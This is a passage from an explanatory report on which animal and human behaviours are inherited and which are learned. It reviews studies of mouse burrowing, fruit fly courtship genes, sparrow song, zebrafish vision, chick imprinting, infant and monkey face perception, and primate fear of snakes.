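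Weber and colleagues compared the mice's DNA at 526 places where the species differ. They found three regions, on separate chromosomes, where an oldfield copy was in each case associated with an entrance tunnel about 3 cm longer. A region on a fourth chromosome was associated with escape tunnels. That fits a single gene deciding whether a mouse digs an escape tunnel, but the genetics is probably less simple. Such a gene should account for nearly all the variation in that trait, and this region accounted for only 6 per cent. The gene may lie some distance from the nearest place they tested, or several genes may have to act together. The three regions for entrance tunnels accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in length. Weber and colleagues think only about 24 per cent of that variation is genetic, so the three regions may account for more than half of the genetic part.

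### Wanting to dig and knowing how

A region of DNA could lengthen a burrow by changing how a mouse digs or by making it keener to dig. Metz and colleagues favoured the second explanation for one region. Young hybrids with the oldfield version were more likely to dig early and dug longer burrows both as juveniles and as adults. They would start sooner and dig for longer if they found digging more rewarding, in which case the region would be affecting something like the reward function.

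Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, found a region that seems to work the other way. They bred deer mice that carried oldfield mouse DNA in one stretch of one chromosome, less than 0.5 per cent of the genome. Mice with one oldfield copy dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, while those dug by siblings without it, from the same cages, averaged 11.0 cm. The gain is small compared with the difference between the species, since in the same kind of enclosure pure oldfield mice averaged 40 cm and deer mice under 9 cm.

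The researchers then filmed mice digging in a transparent tube of sand. Oldfield mice used no movements that deer mice lacked, but they started digging sooner and spent more time digging. Kicks with both hind legs, which throw loose sand out behind the mouse, made up 30 per cent of their digging movements, compared with 3 per cent for deer mice. In the specially bred deer mice, the oldfield region raised the share of kicks from about 4 to 8 per cent but had no detectable effect on how soon they started or how long they dug. This looks like a change to a behaviour program, though the difference in kicking was only just statistically significant and the paper is a preprint.

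An oldfield mouse seems to need both a stronger drive to dig and a different mix of movements to build its burrow. It may also need something else, because neither explains the escape tunnel. Digging for longer would make the first tunnel longer, but nobody knows what makes the mouse start a second one or stop just below the surface. It might follow a fixed sequence, or it might feel uneasy in a nest with only one exit and dig until the feeling stops.

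Harringmeyer and colleagues have not identified which gene in their region matters, or which circuit it changes. They suggest looking at neurons in the spinal cord that coordinate the limbs. Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, doubt that any gene will turn out to be "for burrowing", because most genes do several jobs in different parts of the body. Researchers have got further with nest building by parents. According to Hoekstra and Robinson, crossing two species in the same group of mice led researchers to the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule in the brain. The gene is more active in one species than in the other, and this changes how much nest building the parents do.

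### A switch for courtship

Biologists know much more about the genes behind courtship in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Only males perform the courtship routine. A male turns towards a female, follows her, taps her abdomen with a foreleg, sings to her by vibrating a wing, licks her genitals and tries to mate.

Male and female fruit flies both have a gene called *fruitless*, but they splice it differently. Splicing is when a cell cuts out parts of a gene's RNA copy and joins up the rest. Only the male version of *fruitless* RNA produces a working protein, FruM, which controls the activity of other genes. *The role of fruitless in specifying courtship behaviors across divergent Drosophila species* (2024) reports that about 2,000 neurons, or 2 per cent of the male's total, make FruM, and that males without it can't court females.

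In *fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, Demir and Dickson (2005) edited the *fruitless* gene so that flies of either sex always spliced it in the male way or always in the female way. Males needed male splicing to court normally. Otherwise normal females with male splicing courted other females. They also courted males engineered to produce female pheromones, so a chemical cue was evidently enough to trigger courtship. The females probably didn't learn to court by watching males, because ordinary females have the same chance to watch and don't start courting.

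*The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate* notes that females with the male form of the *fruitless* protein court less than males do and don't attempt copulation. Demir and Dickson therefore overstated the gene's role when they concluded that its splicing "specifies essentially all aspects of a complex innate behavior". *Genetic Control of Courtship Behavior in the Housefly* describes later evidence that *doublesex*, another sex-determination gene, also contributes to courtship.

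*Fruitless* is not enough by itself, and it works more like a switch than a set of instructions for tapping and singing. Genes throughout the genome can build either a male or a female nervous system, and FruM makes certain neurons develop in the male way. Its effect should therefore depend on the rest of the genome. *Courtship Gene Functions Diverge Across Fruit Fly Species* (Neuroscience News) reports that giving the male form of the gene to females of another species, *Drosophila virilis*, had a different outcome than in *D. melanogaster*.

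### Moving a behaviour between species

In a third species, *Drosophila subobscura*, females accept a courting male only if he gives them a gift of regurgitated food, passed mouth to mouth. *D. melanogaster* males do nothing similar. To find the neurons responsible, Tanaka, Hara and colleagues (*Cross-species implementation of an innate courtship behavior*, 2025) activated small groups of the cells that make FruM. They found that gift-giving depends on cells that produce insulin-like hormones and on the neurons that move the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. According to Science News (*A single protein makes lovesick flies spill their guts*), there are only 16 to 18 of the hormone-producing cells, and activating them was enough to make a male regurgitate.

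*D. melanogaster* has the same cells, but they don't normally make FruM. When researchers made them produce it, the cells grew new connections and the males began to give gifts. Nagoya University describes this as the *First transfer of behavior between species through single gene manipulation* (2025). It is also unusually good evidence that the males didn't learn the behaviour. They had no gift-giving males of their own species to copy, and they are unlikely to have discovered it by trial and error because *D. melanogaster* females don't demand gifts.

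The transfer worked because *D. melanogaster* already had almost everything it needed: the hormone-producing cells, a proboscis with neurons to move it, and a courtship routine into which the gift could fit. FruM connected these existing parts, which is how such a small genetic change could add a whole behaviour. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how evolution or development produced the parts. Yusuke Hara, one of the researchers, draws the more limited conclusion that new behaviours don't necessarily require new neurons.

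An animal can also inherit more than one program of behaviour. A worker honeybee usually spends her first two or three weeks on jobs inside the hive, such as nursing larvae, and the rest of her life defending it and foraging. Hoekstra and Robinson describe experiments in which reducing the activity of a single gene, *vg*, made workers forage early. But the colony's needs can also speed up, delay or reverse the move from hive work to foraging. An early study found that almost 40 per cent of the roughly 5,500 genes measured differed in activity between the brains of nurses and foragers. A bee's circumstances can therefore determine which of her inherited programs she uses, without any difference in her genes and not necessarily through learning.

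### Birds that inherit a standard

Birdsong is a harder case, because some birds have to learn their songs and others don't. The eastern phoebe, a North American flycatcher, sings normally even if it has never heard another phoebe. It doesn't need to hear itself either, so its song looks like a program specified by the genome.

*Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn* (Marler, 1999) describes an experiment in which researchers took song sparrow and swamp sparrow eggs from the wild, let canaries hatch them, and then raised the chicks by hand in isolation. All ten birds grew up to sing abnormally, with simpler and slower songs than those of wild birds. Playing recordings to young birds at the right age was enough to produce normal songs, which suggests that sparrows learn to sing.

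But anyone could still tell the two species apart. The researchers measured 12 features of the songs, such as note length and the pauses between notes, and the isolated birds of the two species differed on every one in the same direction as wild birds. A wild song sparrow, for instance, has ten to a dozen different songs, while a swamp sparrow has about three. Isolation cut both repertoires roughly in half, so the song sparrows still had about three times as many. The size of the repertoire therefore depends on experience, while the difference between the species apparently depends on their genes. Marler concluded that it is unhelpful to call a whole behaviour innate or learned, and that researchers should ask what causes particular differences.

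Experiments on deafened birds suggest that a sparrow raised in isolation gets some of its song from an inherited template, a standard it compares its own singing with. A sparrow that can't hear itself sings a much more degraded and variable song than one that can hear itself but has never heard other sparrows. Hearing itself could help the isolated bird only if it had such a standard, and it can't have learned one from other birds. On this account, the young bird tries out sounds, hears how well they match the template, and gradually keeps the better ones.

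The template resembles a reward function more than a behaviour program, because it scores the sounds without specifying the movements that produce them. The bird has to discover those movements by practising. Byrnes's hypothetical songbird learns in much the same way, but a real sparrow's template is incomplete, since isolated birds don't sing normally. In the wild, the template probably also helps the young bird pick out its own species' songs to memorise. The memory then becomes the standard for practice, so the bird partly learns what to reward itself for. Marler mentions evidence that deaf birds' songs have a little structure, and sparrows may also inherit some tendencies in how they move.

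Marler calls this sort of inheritance "instincts to learn", and he applies the phrase beyond birds. A rat that falls ill later avoids the taste or smell of an unfamiliar food it ate hours before. It is much slower to associate the illness with a sound or the food's appearance. When the psychologist John Garcia reported this, reviewers didn't believe him, because the theories of the time implied that an animal could associate any stimulus with any outcome, and only over short intervals. Genes apparently determined which kinds of cause Garcia's rats considered when they learned which food to avoid.

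How much an inherited tendency matters can also depend on the teacher. Mets and Brainard (2018) taught young Bengalese finches from different families with computer-generated songs at various speeds. The birds' adult tempo depended more on their family than on the song they had heard. Young finches that learned from a live adult followed the tutor's tempo more closely, and family made much less difference. The heritability of tempo was therefore high with computer-generated songs and low with live tutors. If the researchers had used only recordings, they might have concluded that experience could do little to change a finch's tempo.

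### Human reflexes and expressions

People inherit some behaviour programs too. A newborn sucks when a nipple touches the inside of its mouth, and it coordinates sucking with swallowing and breathing. A fetus already swallows the fluid around it, so the baby has practised some of the movements, but it has never fed from a breast. The circuit is innate by this report's definition. Newborns also cry before they could have learned that crying brings help, although older babies learn whom to cry for and when it works.

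Laughter is less clear-cut, because it usually begins at three or four months, after a baby has heard plenty of it. But people who were born deaf also laugh, and they sound much like everyone else, so the sound and the breathing pattern are probably inherited. Nearly everything that makes people laugh has to be learned. Tickling may work without much learning, but a pun requires a language, and no gene could specify the words in it.

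Sighted children could learn facial expressions by copying other people. Matsumoto and Willingham (2009) compared photographs of sighted judo athletes at the 2004 Olympics with photographs of blind judo athletes at the Paralympics, some blind from birth and others who had lost their sight later. After winning or losing a medal match, all three groups moved the same facial muscles in the same combinations. The athletes blind from birth can't have learned this by watching others. Their parents may have told them to smile, but few parents would think to explain, or could explain, which muscles to use in disappointment.

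The athletes' expressions also changed between the end of the match and the medal ceremony. Matsumoto and Willingham think that people, including those born blind, learn to manage their expressions in front of others. So people seem to inherit programs for facial expressions, which they can learn to suppress or call up at will. As with laughter, the study shows how people express disappointment but doesn't explain why losing a judo match disappoints them.

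### Why mice and flies are a poor guide to people

These human programs are simpler than an oldfield mouse's burrow. Human genes might also specify something as elaborate as the burrow, such as a way of courting or caring for a child. Zador supports this possibility by pointing out that there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle that mouse brains lack. The animal experiments show that genes can build such programs in a brain. They don't show whether genes have done so in people, and two differences between people and these animals make that harder to determine.

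The first, as Zador recognises, is the length of childhood. A mouse that digs a proper burrow at 17 days has had very little time to learn how. People usually spend well over a decade watching others, practising and being told what to do before they court anyone or raise children. Behaviour that adults everywhere share may therefore come from experiences all children share, rather than from an inherited program.

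People also have a much larger cortex to learn with, and it has unusually direct control over their movements. Researchers have suggested that primates became so dexterous because they evolved more of the neurons that run from the cortex to the spinal cord. Tyssowski, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary expansion of the corticospinal system is linked to dexterity*, support the general idea by comparing two closely related subspecies of deer mice. If much of the cortex learns from scratch, these connections let learned activity produce new movements or override inherited ones. A person can hold her breath, smile at someone she dislikes or stop herself laughing at a funeral, so an inherited program may still be there but predict less of what she does.

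With humans, researchers also can't use the controls that make the mouse experiments convincing. Hoekstra and Robinson describe island deer mice that differed greatly in aggression from those on the mainland. The difference disappeared when researchers raised the offspring of both groups in the same laboratory, so, unlike the difference in burrows, it did not appear to be inherited. Human societies also differ in aggression, but researchers can't raise their children in a common laboratory to find out why.

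## Studies of newborns and of animals raised without normal experience

Researchers can't control how people bring up their children, but they can test a baby within minutes of birth, before it has had much chance to learn. They can also raise other animals without the experience from which they might learn an ability. If a chick that has never seen a hen still prefers a hen to a box, it did not learn the preference from hens.

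An ability that disappears under deprivation is harder to interpret than one that survives. The animal may normally learn the ability from the missing experience, or the experience may only maintain a circuit that is already there. Deprivation can also cause damage that has little to do with learning. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens and found that the visual cortex then hardly responded to that eye. When they closed both eyes, the visual cortex developed surprisingly normally. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) attributes the difference to competition, in which the open eye took over connections that the closed eye would otherwise have kept.

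When a newborn or an animal raised without normal experience shows an ability, researchers cannot easily rule out all learning. A fetus hears and moves, and its eyes produce waves of activity before any light reaches them. These waves might train the visual system. A baby tested an hour after birth has also had an hour of visual experience.

### Zebrafish raised without brain activity

Barabási and colleagues dealt with most of these problems by silencing the whole brain while it grew. They studied young zebrafish, which turn and swim in the same direction when everything they see drifts to one side. In a stream, this keeps them from being swept away. To respond this way, a fish needs cells that detect the direction of movement, circuits that add up the evidence over several seconds, and other circuits that control swimming.

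The researchers first raised fish in complete darkness. The fish had been swimming for several days before they saw anything, yet they turned the right way 94 per cent of the time on the first trial. Over the whole experiment they scored 94.9 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for fish raised normally.

Darkness doesn't stop the brain's spontaneous activity, so the researchers raised other fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that prevents neurons from firing. They kept the fish in it from 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous activity begins, until the sixth day. When they removed the drug, the fish could swim at once. The researchers then tested the fish repeatedly, keeping them in the dark between tests. The fish turned the right way only 55 per cent of the time at first, barely better than guessing, but reached 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent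 after a day.

To check whether the fish were learning very quickly during those hours, the researchers recorded activity across the brain as the drug wore off. The cells had their normal direction preferences as soon as they became active. If the fish had been learning, the cells should at first have responded to movement in any direction and only gradually come to prefer one. The delay was probably due to the drug leaving the body, since normally raised fish also took time to recover after just one hour of exposure.

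The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers recorded from only three of the fish raised in tricaine, and such fish often had hunched backs and swam less than half as often as normal ones. The drug also left some signalling between cells intact, and the researchers think a brain could not form without that signalling. According to Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues (2018), in *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity*, the basic organisation of the tectum, the main visual centre of the zebrafish brain, develops without signals from the eyes, but visual experience affects its finer structure.

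Even so, this is about as close as anyone has come to showing that a vertebrate can inherit a working behaviour program without any learning, even from the brain's own activity. The result fits both Byrnes's theory and Zador's. The fish's response depends largely on the pretectum, a small visual area next to the tectum, and on brainstem circuits, which Byrnes doesn't count among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. The experiment doesn't show whether a mammal's cortex could develop useful responses this way.

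### What a chick follows

A newly hatched chick has to recognise its mother, but no gene could specify what a particular hen looks like. Instead, the chick imprints, becoming attached to a conspicuous object it sees early in life and following it. In the laboratory, the object can be a red box.

In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Johan Bolhuis and Mark Johnson found that imprinting involves more than learning. They showed some chicks a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the species from which chickens descend. Each group came to prefer what it had seen. Over the next day, the chicks' preferences shifted towards the fowl, even among those that had seen only the box. Chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer the fowl if they had been able to move about, for example by running in a wheel in the dark. After the researchers damaged a particular part of the forebrain,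 chicks could no longer learn to prefer the box but still came to prefer the fowl, so the two preferences seem to depend on different circuits.

The inherited preference is not very specific. Johnson and Horn found that the head and neck attracted the chicks, and that a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which eats chicks, worked about as well as the jungle fowl. In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed newly hatched chicks a few moving points of light, placed like the joints of a walking animal. The chicks preferred these to points that moved in other ways, but they liked points that moved like a walking cat as much as points that moved like a walking hen.

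Such mistakes would be rare in nature, because the first large animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother. The crude preference only has to get the chick to look at her, and the chick can then learn her particular features through imprinting. Cannell had this sort of arrangement in mind when he proposed proxy matching.

Justin Wood, a psychologist who raises chicks in automated chambers, has studied how much they need to see to learn those details. In a 2013 experiment, each chick saw only one object in its first week, a computer-generated one shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, many of the chicks could recognise the object from new angles. They may have inherited specialised machinery for understanding objects, or learned a great deal from the few views they had.

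Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested the second possibility in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). They built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained a general-purpose artificial network on the unlabelled images. The network learned only to treat views that occurred close together in time as similar, which was enough for it to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

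The comparison shows that a chick could learn to recognise objects without inheriting any knowledge of them, but not that chicks learn in the same way as the network. A chick also follows the object and is distressed when it vanishes, and nothing in the network would produce that behaviour. Learning to recognise an object doesn't explain this attachment, so the chick presumably inherits some drive that imprinting directs towards a particular object.

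### Faces in the first hour of life

Human newborns also show an early preference for faces. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes, before they had seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow scrambled versions or a blank shape.

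Most psychologists ignored this result for years, partly because it was hard to reconcile with studies of older babies, who showed no preference for faces at one month but did at two. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). Morton and Johnson describe the procedure in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991). An experimenter held each of 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old, and slowly moved a head-shaped board across the baby's view. She had shuffled the boards and saw only their identical backs, so she didn't know which pattern the baby was looking at. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. They preferred the face, but the presence of a pattern made a much bigger difference than the arrangement of the features.

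Morton and Johnson explained the gap at one month by adapting the theory that chicks have two systems. One system, CONSPEC, contains some information about the structure of faces and makes a newborn turn towards them. The other, CONLERN, learns what faces look like and, from about two months, begins to affect where the baby looks. In the experiments by Johnson and colleagues, babies' tendency to follow faces further than other patterns declined in the second month. When babies sat still and looked at pictures, five-week-olds showed no preference, but ten-week-olds preferred a face with proper features to one with only three blobs in place of the eyes and mouth.

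CONSPEC may need very little information. Young babies can't see much of a face beyond its outline and some dark areas around the eyes and mouth, so three dark blobs in the right arrangement might be enough to attract them. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004), in *Can a nonspecific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?*, argue that the evidence doesn't require even this simple a face template. They found that newborns prefer photographs of real faces too, but concluded that this comes from a general preference for patterns with more in the top half than in the bottom half. Faces fit this description because they have two eyes above one mouth.

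Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade suggest in *Cortex Is Cortex* that such a bias might come from the superior colliculus, which directs the eyes towards conspicuous things and is more sensitive to the upper part of the visual field. This sensitivity would be useful to many animals, because what happens above the horizon often matters for survival. If they are right, babies look at faces because of a bias that evolved for other reasons.

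A preference for top-heavy patterns doesn't explain everything. Newborns also prefer dark eyes surrounded by lighter areas to the reverse, although Livingstone and colleagues note that this too may come from a simpler response to contrast. Rosa-Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) found that chicks that had never seen a face preferred face-like patterns even to more top-heavy ones, and showed no general preference for top-heavy patterns. Chicks evidently inherit something closer to a face detector, though human babies may not.

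The dispute matters less than it might seem for the question of what people inherit. Most top-heavy patterns a newborn sees at close range are faces, so even a general bias toward such patterns would pick out faces reliably enough for the baby to learn from them. The bias would then act as an innate face detector, whatever it originally evolved to do. The two views still differ over how much natural selection has adapted babies specifically to other people.

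### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two teams have raised monkeys without exposure to faces, which nobody can do with children, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) reported that infant monkeys kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months preferred photographs of human and monkey faces to those of other objects, and could tell individual faces apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they were good at distinguishing faces of that species but had great difficulty distinguishing those of the other. Sugita concluded that monkeys are born with a broad ability to process faces, which experience then narrows.

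Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks so that the monkeys would not see faces. They played with the monkeys several times a day, and the monkeys could hear and smell others behind a curtain. The researchers then scanned the brains of these three monkeys and four raised normally. All four normally raised monkeys had face patches, areas of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In the three raised without seeing faces, this response was weak and inconsistent or absent. These three had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, so the deprivation had not damaged their vision in general.

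When the researchers showed them pictures that contained both faces and hands, the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and the others looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is learned. On their account, infants come to find faces interesting because the animals that have them provide so many good things.

They also dispute Sugita's evidence, saying that neither the preference for faces nor the ability to tell them apart was statistically significant in his monkeys raised without seeing faces. The test they cite for the preference may not have been a simple comparison between faces and objects. Other researchers have accepted Sugita's interpretation. Zador cites a preference for faces in monkeys that have never seen one as an example of inherited and learned abilities working together. The review *Face processing in animal models* adds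 that three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces also seemed to have a coarse idea of what a face looks like.

Some of the conflict may come from what the teams compared. Sugita compared faces with other objects, while Arcaro and colleagues compared them with hands. Arcaro's monkeys had spent their lives with people whose faces they never saw, but who held them and played with them using gloved hands, so it is not surprising that hands interested them more. They might still have been more interested in faces than in a hammer or a chair.

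The ability to tell faces apart may not need an inherited face system either. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network on pictures from which they had removed every face. It could still distinguish faces without a significant loss of accuracy, and some of its units responded mainly to faces, though they were less specialised than usual. Sugita's monkeys might similarly have used skills learned from looking at other things.

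### A crude detector with a cortex that learns

Morton and Johnson's theory could reconcile the two monkey experiments if monkeys are born with a crude face detector outside the cortex, probably involving the superior colliculus. In normal life, this detector would make the infant look at faces, and the cortex would learn from them. If the infant never saw a face, the cortex would have nothing to learn from and would form no face patches. The early detector would meanwhile lose control over where the monkey looks, much as human babies stop following simple face patterns in their second month.

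Arcaro and colleagues' deprived monkeys saw no faces until they were at least 90 days old. An early preference might have faded by then, so the experiment doesn't rule out a face detector that works at birth. The finding in three-week-old macaques fits this explanation well. Sugita's finding fits it less well, because those monkeys were at least six months old when they first saw faces. If they did prefer faces, either the early detector lasts longer in monkeys or they had some other reason to look.

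Livingstone and colleagues, who include three of the researchers from the welders' mask experiment, say they support the two-stage theory as long as the first stage is not a template for faces. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because both accept that something outside the cortex makes newborns look towards faces and that the cortex needs experience to specialise in them.

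Several findings would count against the theory:

- If face-deprived monkeys had no preference for faces even in their first days, there would be no inherited detector for the cortex to learn from.
- If infants whose superior colliculus didn't work still came to look at faces at the usual age, the detector would be unnecessary, and learning from reward might be enough.
- If researchers found true face patches in a newborn that had never seen a face, the cortex would have inherited more than the theory allows.

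Some defenders of inborn face patches argue that the monkeys raised without seeing faces may have been born with these patches and lost them through disuse, as a kitten loses the connections from an eye kept closed. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such patches at birth, and that the argument is nearly impossible to refute. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as usual, even after they started seeing faces. This doesn't settle the question, because it could happen either if inherited patches had withered or if the best period for learning had passed.

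In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined scans of 65 babies and found that several areas of the cortex respond selectively to faces early in infancy. But the youngest baby was 2.6 months old, and most babies of that age have spent many hours looking at faces, so these scans also leave open whether the responses depend on experience.

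### Why face patches form in the same place

Face patches form in nearly the same place in every normally raised monkey, which is one reason to suspect that genes specify them. Arcaro and colleagues instead attribute their location to where monkeys look and to a map of the visual field that the visual cortex already contains at birth. One part of the map represents the centre of gaze, and others represent the edges. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces fall on the centre of the map, and the patches form there. Scenes fill the whole view, and the areas for scenes form in parts of the map that represent the edges.

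If this is right, it weakens one part of Turner's argument that learned concepts are inaccessible to genes, because a learned category would have a predictable location in the brain. But an inherited circuit connected to that location would still work badly in a monkey raised by people in masks, whose usual face region responded most strongly to hands.

Where people look can't be the whole explanation, however. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* describes brain scans of people born blind, taken while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Their lateral fusiform gyrus, the part of the cortex that contains the face area in sighted people, responded selectively to faces. Something other than gaze must have produced this response, perhaps inherited long-distance connections between that area and others. But the participants had had years to learn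 what a face feels like, so the result doesn't show that they were born recognising faces.

### How much detail the detectors contain

The inherited detectors in these experiments seem to respond to a few simple features: a head and neck, the way an animal moves, or dark areas arranged roughly like eyes and a mouth. They can distinguish a parent from a box but not from a polecat. In zebrafish, inherited circuits respond very precisely to the direction of movement, but direction is much simpler to define than a mother or a friend.

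Newborns may have more detectors than these experiments can reveal. Researchers know most about sight, which is poor in human newborns, and might find more detectors in smell, touch or hearing. Some detectors may also mature months or years after birth, and these are hard to study in people because the child has had time to learn by then. Studies of infants' reactions to snakes and their preference for helpful characters have the same problem.

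An animal's social life also need not depend on any one detector. Arcaro and colleagues report that the three monkeys raised without seeing faces fitted in normally when they later joined groups of other young monkeys. They had already heard and smelled other monkeys, and had been held and played with every day, so their interest in company had evidently developed through other senses.

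## Human fear, kinship and sexual attraction

Dangerous animals, siblings and sexual partners all affected our ancestors' chances of surviving and leaving descendants. If genes specify any adult fears and desires fairly directly, the ones involving these three are reasonable candidates. A child with a behaviour program for avoiding snakes would shrink from the first one she saw. A child with only an innate detector would notice the snake quickly but might have to learn to fear it. A child with neither should learn to fear snakes no more easily than she would learn to fear flowers.

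### Monkeys that watched frightened monkeys

Human adults are poor subjects for testing whether fear of snakes is inherited, because nearly all of them have heard bad things about snakes. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory have had no chance to learn that snakes are dangerous, and many show no fear when they first meet one. Monkeys that grew up in the wild are terrified of snakes, so the species doesn't seem to inherit the fear itself. In the 1980s Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that most laboratory monkeys quickly became afraid of snakes after watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one, and were still afraid three months later.

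Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything they saw other monkeys fear. They filmed two frightened monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the tape so that the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction either to other toy snakes or to artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory monkeys watched one of the two versions in 12 sessions, and then had to reach over a toy snake or the flowers to get food. Those that had watched the snake version hesitated much longer than before and showed more distress, while those that had watched the flower version took the food as readily as before.

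In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films in which another monkey appeared to panic at a toy crocodile and stay calm near a toy rabbit, or the reverse. Those that saw panic at the crocodile learned to fear it. Those that saw panic at the rabbit feared neither toy, although their film also showed the crocodile. The monkeys evidently learned to fear the crocodile only when the panic appeared to be a response to it.

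In a companion experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did, so dullness probably doesn't explain why monkeys ignored the flowers in the fear experiment. The bias seems to affect what monkeys learn to fear, rather than their general ability to learn about flowers. Similarly, Garcia's rats readily associated an illness with a taste but not with a sound.

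Cook and Mineka couldn't say what snakes and crocodiles have in common that sets them apart from flowers and rabbits. The toys lacked sliminess and sudden movement, which people often mention when they explain why an animal frightens them. There is little evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys may have a crude snake detector that a toy crocodile happens to set off. The experiments used only four kinds of object, too few to show how crude it is. Cook and Mineka suggested trying turtles, which are reptiles but never hunted monkeys, and testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes.

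### A fear module in people?

Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that humans evolved a fear module that responds preferentially to dangers that threatened our ancestors, works automatically, is hard to control by thinking, and has its own circuitry centred on the amygdala.

Much of the human evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers look at pictures and get a mild electric shock after some of them. The volunteers soon start to sweat slightly when they see those pictures. When the shocks stop, the response fades, which psychologists call extinction. If people are prepared to fear snakes and spiders, the response should fade more slowly for pictures of these animals than for pictures of flowers or mushrooms.

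In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of this prediction and concluded that the effect replicates poorly, since only 10 of the 27 tests they listed were statistically significant. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that a small study can easily miss a real effect. He corrected some entries, which left 11 significant results out of 26. He also estimated that the effect, leaving out studies by Öhman's own group, accounts for only about 1.2 per cent of the relevant variation. A typical study had 54 participants and would detect an effect that small somewhere between 27 and 54 per cent of the time. If every study had a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, the expected number of significant results would be

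26 × 0.4 ≈ 10,

which is close to what the studies found. Del Giudice concludes that the effect is probably real but may be too weak to explain phobias, and that the evidence is "far from conclusive".

The claim that thinking has little control over these fears looks weaker. When experimenters told volunteers that no more shocks would come, the volunteers' learned responses to snakes and spiders weakened as much as those to guns. Guns are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone to fear them, so cultural learning might explain both sets of responses.

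Neither result undermines the monkey experiments, because the human studies mostly measured how long a learned response lasted, while Cook and Mineka found a difference in whether the monkeys learned the fear at all.

### What babies do when they see a snake

Babies have had less time than adults to hear about snakes. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed six-month-olds photographs matched for colour, brightness and size, and measured how much their pupils widened, a sign of arousal. In 16 babies, the average was 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. This difference could have been a response to animals in general, and when the same babies saw snakes mixed with fish, their pupils widened by 0.16 mm for both. The researchers suspected that arousal from the snakes had carried over to the fish, so they showed only snakes to 16 new babies and only fish to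 another 16. This time the averages were 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish.

That difference is only just statistically significant. The same snake pictures also produced nearly twice the response in the second study as in the first, a gap as large as the one between snakes and fish. Wide pupils don't show that a baby is afraid. In an earlier study of seven-month-olds, pupils widened more at happy faces than at fearful ones. Denzer's (2018) commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* disputes both the link between pupil size and fear and the assumption that spiders and snakes threatened early primates. Hoehl and colleagues don't claim that the babies were frightened. They note that there is little evidence that toddlers fear or avoid live snakes and spiders, and they think early arousal makes these fears easier to learn.

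LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, reject the traditional view that snakes, spiders, heights and strangers are the first things infants fear. They also think researchers use "fear" too loosely. According to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, they would call a response fear only if it combined a negative emotional reaction with something else, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and they would expect it to grow with the threat. In Adolph's research on heights, babies who have just started to crawl go over a dangerous edge, while experienced crawlers stop at it, often without seeming upset, so their avoidance alone would not count as fear. These findings count against Cannell's suggestion that genes directly specify a fear of heights, unless that fear appears later.

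Children pay attention to snakes from an early age, whether or not they fear them. Rutgers University, where LoBue works, describes an experiment in which three-year-olds picked out photographs of snakes faster than photographs of flowers, frogs or caterpillars. Children who weren't afraid of snakes were just as fast as those who were.

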